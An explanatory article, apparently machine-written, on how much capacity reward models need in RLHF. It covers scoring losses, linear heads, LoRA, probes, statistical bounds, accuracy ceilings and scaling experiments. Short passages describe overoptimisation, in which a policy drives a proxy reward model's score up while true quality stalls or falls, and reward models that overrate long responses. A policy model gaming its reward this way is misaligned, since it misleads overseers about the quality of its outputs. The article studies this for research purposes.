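# How much capacity reward models need to represent human preferences

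## What is a reward model, and where does its capacity lie?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to track how much people would favour the response. Developers fit it to human comparisons, then use its scores to train or steer a language model. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now used alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models cover much of what those other methods don't, such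 as style and other qualities that people find easier to recognise than to specify.

A reward model's capacity is the range of preference functions it can represent and, in practice, learn from its training data. Nearly all of its parameters are in its backbone, the pretrained language model it is built on. But the training method also limits what the model's score can mean, regardless of the network's size.

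### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on human judgements that compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. In InstructGPT, an early and influential use of RLHF at OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The judgements are noisy, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the project's paper, reports that its trained labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

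Because people disagree, the usual approach treats each comparison as a draw from a probability. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes that probability depend on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two answers about the function of mitochondria. The short, correct answer got 1.23 and the long, inaccurate one got −0.92. That difference of 2.15 corresponds to a probability of about 90% that the correct answer is preferred.

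Training runs the formula in reverse. The network scores both responses in a pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choice the labeller made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* shows that this is ordinary maximum likelihood.

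### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt therefore leaves every predicted probability for that prompt unchanged. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt, so the data determine the scores only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent, and prove that they lead to the same optimal policy in the standard form of RLHF, where the policy is the language model being trained. Because the loss does not set a zero point, the InstructGPT team shifted the scores to make responses written by labellers average 0.

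The offset doesn't matter when choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt, but it does when comparing scores across prompts, for instance to filter a training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained matched reward models on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within a prompt, while another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. But when each version selected the highest-scoring 30% of responses pooled across all prompts, the differences-only version's selection was 0.118 points less helpful on average. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, misses this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

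However, the offsets in trained models carry some information about prompt-level quality, even though the pairwise loss doesn't require the networks to learn it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores of six open reward models, three of them trained purely on pairwise preferences. The helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

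### The backbone and the head

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one, layer by layer. The list that comes out of the top layer is the token's final hidden state. An ordinary language model then multiplies this hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, to predict which token comes next. A reward model, as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying such models, describes it, has a single row in that place. The score is

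r(x, y) = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the response y, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights w and the constant b make up the output head. The last token is the natural place to read from, because these models process text from left to right and only the final position can draw on the entire prompt and response.

Researchers have built reward models on language models since at least 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* initialised its reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final output, on the grounds that judging text requires understanding language. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave the same reason for building its reward model on LLaMA-7B. In September 2026, *CRISP* still used a randomly initialised linear head on the last token of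 Qwen3 backbones with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and trained the backbone and head together.

The linear head holds a very small share of a reward model's parameters, because it needs only one weight for each number in the hidden state. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes and hidden widths of several open reward models, from which this share can be calculated.

| Parameters in the reward model | Hidden width, and so weights in the head | Parameters per head weight |
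|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1,024 | about 590,000 |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | about 2 million |
| 20 billion | 6,144 | about 3.3 million |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model computes its final score with a linear head of about 4,096 weights. The head can only measure how far a hidden state lies along one fixed direction. If the value of a joke depends on whether the user is grieving, the backbone has to compute that interaction and represent it along this direction, because the head's weighted sum cannot create it.

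The head also affects how well a reward model judges responses. Liu and colleagues built pairs in which one response is sound and the other matches its length and tone but contains a deliberate flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. In the categories they identified as weak spots, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3, scored the sound response higher in 53% of test pairs. They then used a small set of examples that the model had ranked incorrectly to estimate the directions in which the hidden states of flawed responses differed from those of sound ones. When they subtracted those directions from the head's 1,024 weights and left the backbone unchanged, the rate rose to 86%.

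The hidden states must already have contained much of the information needed to tell the responses apart, and the head had been weighting it badly. So a wrong score is weak evidence that the backbone is too small. However, the same edit lowered the model's accuracy on the coding questions of a separate benchmark from 44% to 37%.

Other designs include heads with several outputs and generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text. *RRC* (2026) counts generative reward models as the second mainstream type.

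### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the top one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-n as a mild form of optimisation that needs no further training. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

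Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and researchers usually measure how far with the KL divergence. To calculate it, they sample responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. An unchanged policy gives 0. A value of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the sampled responses are, on a geometric average, about 7.4 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

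For best-of-n there is a convenient formula. Give every possible response its percentile u in the score ranking, from 0 to 1. One random sample has a uniformly distributed percentile; the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence between the two distributions is the integral of n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) evaluates. The log n comes straight out. The remaining term is (n−1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. Hence

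KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3 nats.

Researchers long used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat. This condition usually holds for long texts but can fail badly for one-word answers.

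In reinforcement learning, developers typically subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward, so that the policy maximises

average score − β · KL(new policy, starting policy),

with β setting the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it trained on. A KL figure doesn't transfer between the two methods, however. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used up far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

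### Gold and proxy reward models

Checking whether high-scoring responses are actually good would require fresh human judgements at every stage of optimisation, for every reward model studied. Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shows how far the proxy has diverged from its target.

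Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with current models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also ran versions with noisy labels, in which about a third of the comparisons differed from the gold model's strict ranking. The noise makes the setup more like human data, but the setup still replaces many people who may want different things with one network that ranks everything consistently.

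### What "enough capacity" can mean

The question of whether a reward model has enough capacity can mean three different things, which the following sections discuss separately.

One question about capacity is whether the network can represent the preferences at all, under the best possible setting of its parameters. This depends on the network's size and on the decision to use a single score. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a single score can fit the preferences if and only if their log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each of those is a score difference of 1, so A must score 2 higher than C, and the model has to predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time. If they in fact do so only 73% of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons, whether the backbone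 has 0.6 billion parameters or 70 billion. Gold and proxy experiments can't expose this problem because the gold model's preferences already come from a single score.

A network may be able to represent the preferences and still fail to learn them from the comparisons available. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving, though the team noted that other internal results contradicted this. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as much data helped considerably.

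A reward model can rank ordinary responses well but misjudge the unusual ones that optimising for high scores finds. Best-of-1,000 sampling, for example, keeps only the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, so it favours responses the model has overrated. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

A bigger network may delay that point, but the amount of data also limits the gain. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, Aouad and colleagues prove that the achievable gain grows no faster than the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The proof makes no assumption about how the proxy is fitted, so a larger network cannot raise the limit within that simplified model.

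## How is the capacity of a reward model measured?

Researchers usually measure a reward model's capacity by its number of parameters. That number is easy to look up, but two models with the same number can differ widely in the preferences they can learn. Researchers also examine how much of a network has to change in training, what its hidden states contain, how many comparisons it needs to learn from, and how well it predicts judgements held back from training.

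### Counting parameters

A network's total parameter count covers every weight it stores, while its active count covers only the weights used on a given input. In an ordinary network the two are equal. A mixture of experts has several parallel sub-networks and uses only some of them for each input, so its active count can be much smaller than its total. Neither count alone gives a fair comparison with an ordinary network, because the total is a better guide to how much a network can store and the active count is a better guide to how much computation it does per response.

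The number of trainable parameters is a more confusing measure. Many developers train reward models with low-rank adaptation, a method from *LoRA* (2021) that freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. Suppose a weight matrix W is 4,096 × 4,096, so it has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product BA to W, where B is 4,096 × 16, A is 16 × 4,096, and 16 is the rank. Training adjusts only the 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers in A and B, about 0.8% as many as W contains.

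For an input h, the layer now computes Wh + BAh. The first term still uses all 16.8 million frozen weights, which hold what the network learned in pretraining, so the layer's capacity has not fallen to 0.8% of what it was. Only the correction, BAh, is narrow, because A reduces the input to 16 numbers before B turns them into a change in the output. After training, developers can add BA to W and get an ordinary matrix of the original size.

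*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compares LoRA with full training on reward models built from several sizes of Google's PaLM 2. S is the largest size compared and XXS the smallest. The figures are accuracies on held-out data.

| Backbone and training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation | Controlling a phone interface |
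|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S, all weights | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| PaLM 2 S, LoRA rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| PaLM 2 S, LoRA rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |
| PaLM 2 XXS, all weights | 73.4% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 84.4% |

The larger backbone with a rank-1 correction beat the fully trained small one on all four tasks, even though training changed less than 0.1% of its parameters. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 multiplied the number of trainable parameters by 16 but brought no consistent gain. In these experiments, the frozen backbone mattered more than the number of trainable parameters.

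The number of trainable parameters does become a limit when there is enough to learn. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, quotes a finding that LoRA falls behind full training on datasets that exceed its capacity. With very little data, training more parameters can give worse results. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) used small sets of comparisons to teach reward models for simulated robots a new style of doing the same task. On a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, robots trained with a rank-16 correction to the reward model scored 1,044 on the original task, against 210 when all the reward model's weights were retrained. They also did better on the new style. On a drawer-closing task with 200 comparisons, full retraining taught the new style better but somewhat reduced performance on the original task. These networks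 had only three hidden layers of 256 units, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

### Intrinsic dimension

If a rank-1 correction is enough, how few free parameters would do? The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions in which training still succeeds. To estimate it, researchers write the network's full list of parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pretrained starting point, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those d numbers across all the parameters. They train only z, and repeat with different values of d until they find the smallest one that works. By convention, "works" means reaching 90% of the score that full training achieves. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

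Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this to language models of the time. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training examples. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, RoBERTa-Large needed 774 and BERT-Base needed 8,030. Across a wider set of pretrained models, the intrinsic dimension fell as the parameter count rose. It also fell steadily during pretraining when the researchers trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch.

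So a low intrinsic dimension means that the pretrained backbone is already close to doing the task, not that the network has low capacity. The 207 numbers fit in under a kilobyte, but they are useless without the weights of RoBERTa-Large. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026), which uses the same method on networks that predict the properties of materials, makes the related point that the method does not reduce the size of the deployed network.

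The 90% convention is also lenient for preferences, where guessing already gives 50%. A reward model that reaches 70% accuracy with full training would pass at 63%, which keeps only 13 of the 20 points by which full training beats chance. The 2020 results are also for text classification, but Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models inside a low-dimensional subspace for simulated control tasks. Their method learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as four other ways of tracking a network's uncertainty, which suggests that the restriction reduced efficiency little on those tasks.

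### What the hidden states contain

Another approach is to count how many directions a reward model's final hidden states use. Stacking the hidden states for many responses gives a table with one row per response. The table's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) defines the effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of their total. If the singular values were 60, 30, 9 and 1, the effective rank would be 3. With a threshold of 90% it would be 2, so effective ranks are comparable only at the same threshold.

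Effective rank depends on how much the hidden states vary in each direction, regardless of whether that variation matters. Differences in topic or language could take up many directions without affecting which response people prefer, while the hidden states might vary little along the one direction that the reward head reads. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reduced the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the 50 directions of greatest variation. A linear classifier could still tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems about 80% of the time. Those 50 directions therefore held much of the relevant information, but the experiment doesn't show what the other 4,000 or so would have added.

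A low rank can also come from the task. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) studied a reward model that scores each possible next token after a partial text. Its scores form a table with a row for each partial text and a column for each token. The network could fit an artificial table whose rank was higher than its own hidden width, but when trained on toxicity or sentiment data, it tended to produce low-rank tables. Measuring only the trained model would have underestimated what the network could represent. Similarly, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that adding outputs to a reward model stops helping because the training data reflect only a few distinct qualities and further outputs pick up noise.

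Probes test whether a reward model represents particular qualities of a response. Huo and colleagues froze a range of open reward models and trained linear classifiers on each model's final hidden state to predict how people or earlier annotators had rated a response. They tested harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each. The easy version of the test has two classes per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

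| Model | Parameters | Harmlessness, easy | Average of six, easy | Average of six, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, no preference training | 2 billion | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2, no preference training | 27 billion | 70.2% | 67.5% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, no preference training | 8 billion | 80.4% | 75.2% | 62.0% |
| Skywork-Reward on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 89.0% | 79.2% | 66.5% |
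| Skywork-Reward on Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 87.2% | 78.2% | 67.7% |
| URM on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 87.5% | 80.6% | 68.9% |

No model scored highest on all six qualities. The reward models did better than the models without preference training, but size had little to do with the ranking. Without preference training, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored below the 2-billion one. Its low score can't be due to a limit on what the larger network can represent, because a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B was among the best. A linear probe detects only what can be recovered with a weighted sum, and these classifiers were trained for a single pass over the data.

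The averages on the easy version need careful interpretation. Two weak reward models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, got almost identical scores on all six qualities, including 54.5% on harmlessness and about 91% on complexity. Most of the better models also scored about 91% on complexity, where 87% of the training examples belong to one class. Many of the classifiers probably just learned to give the more common answer. If so, a classifier that had learned nothing else would average around 74%. Harmlessness separates the models much better, with nearly balanced classes and scores from 54.5% to 90.9%.

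Even so, probe accuracy helped predict how well a reward model would work for training a policy. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two backbones and between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and then trained a policy against each. Average probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's. For RewardBench, a standard test of pairwise accuracy, the correlation was 0.34. Ten models from one family are a small sample. A probe also shows only that the hidden state contains the information, and a badly weighted head can still fail to use it, as the head-editing experiment by Liu and colleagues showed.

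### How many comparisons a network needs

Statistical theory approaches capacity by looking at the data. Zhou and Biyik point out that each comparison provides at most one bit of information. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons hold at most 12.5 kilobytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. The comparisons can't determine all those weights, so most of what the model does has to come from pretraining.

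Theorists measure how flexible a whole family of functions is. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of scores above and below some set of thresholds. For a linear head with 4,096 weights and a constant, on a frozen backbone, it is at most 4,097. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every member of the family lies within a small distance of one of them. For example, in the family w·x, with w and x both between 0 and 1, every function is within 0.1 of one with w equal to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so five functions are enough. Each additional parameter multiplies the covering number, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Ruling out the wrong functions takes more data when there are more distinct functions to choose between.

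Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the simplest case, where the backbone is fixed and the true reward is a linear function of its d features. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is at most about

C · √(d / n),

where C is a constant and the error counts only along directions in which the compared responses differ. For 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.2, and halving it takes four times as much data. They also prove that a small error in this sense may not be enough. In some cases, choosing the response with the highest estimated reward does badly however many comparisons there are, because the estimate can be far too high for responses that rarely appeared in the data. This happens even though the model family contains the true reward function,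 so extra capacity would not help.

Real reward models train the backbone too. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, cover that case by splitting the error in two. The approximation error is how far the best possible network of a given shape is from the true reward function, and it shrinks as the network gets wider or deeper. The stochastic error comes from having a finite sample, and their bound on it grows with the size of the network. Balancing the two gives a recommended shape, with a width that depends on the number of inputs d and a depth that increases with the number of comparisons N. They favour depth because the parameter count grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth. At that shape, and if the comparisons cover all the options well enough, the squared error of the estimated reward falls at least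 as fast as

N^(−β / (d + 2β)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here β is the smoothness of the true reward function, roughly the number of derivatives it has.

The theorem also shows how much clear preferences help. The loss from picking the wrong response is at most proportional to the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Here α is 0 when close calls may be common and approaches 1 when people nearly always have a clear favourite. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1 when α is 0 and to about 0.001 when α is close to 1.

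Luo and colleagues tested the trade-off on an artificial problem with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons. Their networks ranged from 64 to about 20 million parameters. Performance improved with size at first and then got worse, but a broad range of network shapes did almost equally well.

This result helps describe the factors involved, but it is no use for choosing a model size. For a ten-input problem with β = 2, the theorem's formula gives a width of about a million units, 250 times that of the widest network in the experiment. If the input were a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the formula would give a width of 70 trillion, and halving the error bound would take 2^2050 times as much data. The bounds are this loose because they must hold for every reward function of the given smoothness, including ones far stranger than any human preference. They also assume that the network learns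 only from the comparisons. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive bounds that depend on the intrinsic dimension instead of the full parameter count, which partly accounts for pretraining, but their bounds are for classification.

### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Most researchers judge a reward model by its predictions. Held-out accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the response people chose gets the higher score. Held-out loss applies the training loss function to the same test data, and it also depends on how confident each prediction was. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being chosen, people choose that response 80% of the time.

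Accuracy has a ceiling whenever people disagree. Suppose that in half of the test pairs people split 60/40, and in the other half 90/10, and that each test label comes from one person chosen at random. The best any model can do is to predict the majority's choice every time. It will then be right on 60% of the first half and 90% of the second, for an average of

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%.

No amount of capacity can raise that figure. The loss has a floor for the same reason, but models at the accuracy ceiling can still differ in loss. The table shows this for three hypothetical models that always favour the majority's choice.

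| Probability given to the majority's choice | Accuracy | Average loss | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on the contested pairs, 90% on the clear ones | 75% | 0.50 | Yes |
| 75% on every pair | 75% | 0.56 | Yes |
| 90% on every pair | 75% | 0.65 | No |

The second model is calibrated, yet it can't tell a contested pair from a clear one. Only the loss separates it from the first.

The real ceiling is usually unknown, but agreement rates between people help to locate it. Besides the 73% among InstructGPT's main labellers, a second group on that project, who had produced none of the training data, agreed about 77% of the time, and the researchers on the earlier summarisation project about 73%. It is tempting to read these figures as ceilings. But two people agree less often than the best predictor is right, because either of them may hold the minority view. In the example above, they agree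 on 52% of the contested pairs (0.6² + 0.4²) and 82% of the clear ones, or 67% overall, although the ceiling is 75%. In general, if the agreement rate is a, the ceiling lies between a and

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate of 73% between annotators puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. The ceiling is 73% if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and 84% if all pairs are equally contested. A reward model with 76% accuracy could therefore be at the ceiling or as much as 8 percentage points below it.

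A ceiling also shrinks the measured difference between models. Suppose a small reward model always picks the majority's choice on the clear pairs and guesses on the contested ones. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. A larger model that picks the majority's choice on every pair scores 75%. Scored against the majority's choices, the small model would get 75% and the larger one 100%, but the usual test shows a gap of only 5 points. If the small model matched the majority on 80% of the contested pairs, the gap would be 2 points, while each model's score on a test of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The larger model would then seem not to justify its extra cost. Collecting several judgements for each test pair and scoring models against the majority removes most of this problem.

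All three measures rely on ordinary test responses, so researchers also track the gold score when they optimise a policy.

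## How does accuracy change as reward models grow?

Comparing published reward models doesn't reliably show the effect of size, because they usually differ in their training data too. *RM-R1* (2025) found that in two families of released models, InternLM2 and Skywork, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed those with 20 or 27 billion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on curated comparisons beat a 70-billion-parameter one on all but two benchmarks. To isolate the effect of size, researchers run controlled sweeps, training several sizes of one backbone on the same comparisons with the same recipe.

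### The early sweeps

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the number of parameters raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11 points, and going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add about 3.

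The team ran further tests on two reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. On summaries of news articles, which neither had trained on, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time and the smaller one 62.4%. The team also reversed the roles of the people in a summary. The larger model preferred the original 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%, so the larger model made fewer than half as many errors. But even the larger model favoured long summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

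OpenAI's WebGPT project (2021), which trained language models to answer questions using a text-based web browser, found nearly the reverse. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by only about 0.4, though the trend for parameters was noisier.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. For the comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted the formula

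accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They did not state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are the usual convention in machine learning, and they give 0.5 points per doubling of size and 1.0 per doubling of data. These rates are close to WebGPT's for size and the summarisation project's for data. With base 10 they would be less than half as large.

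Using natural logarithms, going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters adds 0.007 × log 100, or 3.2 points, which would take a model trained on 80,000 comparisons from 68.8% to 72%. Ten times as many comparisons would add 0.015 × log 10, or 3.5 points. Ten times the data therefore raises accuracy slightly more than a hundred times the parameters, whichever base the logarithm uses. Developers also pay for the comparisons only once, whereas a model 100 times larger needs roughly 100 times as much computation for every response it scores. However, the researchers had fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons, so applying the formula to 800,000 is an extrapolation.

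The Anthropic team also warned that the formula did not fit every dataset. When they trained on the comparisons from the summarisation project, they saw a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggested this might be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. The change falls within the range of sizes that the summarisation project tested, so the project's figure of 1.8 points per doubling may average one steep stretch with flatter ones. If so, it would be a poor guide to the gains from further growth.

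*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found modest gains on similar kinds of judgement. It used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to predict which of two responses people preferred, and average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.7%. The table converts the results of all four projects into percentage points per doubling of model size.

| What people judged | Parameters | Gain per doubling of size | Gain per doubling of data |
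|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020) | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Answers written with a web browser (2021) | up to 175 billion | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness of replies (2022) | 13 million to 52 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Helpfulness of replies (2026) | 0.5 to 7 billion | 1.1 | not tested |
| Harmlessness of replies (2026) | 0.5 to 7 billion | 0.9 | not tested |
| Summaries (2026) | 0.5 to 7 billion | 0.6 | not tested |

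All of these gains are positive, but they vary more than fourfold, so no single rate applies to human preferences in general.

The Anthropic formula also treats size and data as independent, so doubling the data adds the same amount of accuracy at every model size. Later experiments contradict this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. *AceMath* (2024) found the opposite on hard mathematics. On primary-school word problems, all its reward models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, improved with more training. On college-level problems, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion barely did. Extra comparisons may let a small model catch up on easy judgements, but they do little when the material is too difficult for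 it.

### WorldPM: 15 million votes and models up to 72 billion parameters

The early sweeps mostly used fewer than 100,000 comparisons, because human judgements are expensive. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced paid labellers with the votes that forum users give to each other's answers. For each pair of answers to the same question, it treated the one with more net votes as preferred. In a trial with 800,000 pairs per site, models trained on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, did better on other preference tests than models trained on votes from Reddit or Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum predicted general human preferences about as well as one trained on all of StackExchange.

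The team then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets from other sources, sorted into three groups.

The adversarial tests contain responses that look good but have a planted flaw, such as a factual error or an answer to a different question. Reward models of every size got better at spotting these flaws as the training data grew. On all three tests, the loss fell as a power law of the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by a roughly constant percentage.

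The objective tests have right or wrong answers and cover programming, mathematics, specialist knowledge and following explicit instructions. Size made much more difference here. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise to any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one programming test and on instruction-following, but its loss rose on harder tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six as training went on.

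The subjective tests record preferences from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots; from trained annotators, in the HelpSteer2 dataset; and from GPT-4, acting as a judge. On these tests, more training data did not reduce the loss at any model size, and in some cases the loss rose. The smallest model did clearly worse than the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which did not differ notably from each other.

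### Does style explain the missing trend?

Wang and colleagues suspected that their larger models had learned to care less about style than the people and AI judges in the subjective tests did. To check, they measured four features of each response: its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature they calculated the difference between two responses as a share of their total. If one response has 300 tokens and the other 100, the difference in length is (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5, before a final normalisation. They then predicted the test labels from

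R = α · (difference in reward scores) + β · (differences in style),

and chose α and β to give the lowest loss. This gives every reward model the best available correction for the style preferences in that test. For the comparison without style control, they set β to zero and still fitted α.

Style control made a substantial difference on the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 judgements, but hardly any on HelpSteer2. On the first two, the difference grew with model size and training. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model generally outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one, but it remained slightly behind on the GPT-4 judgements.

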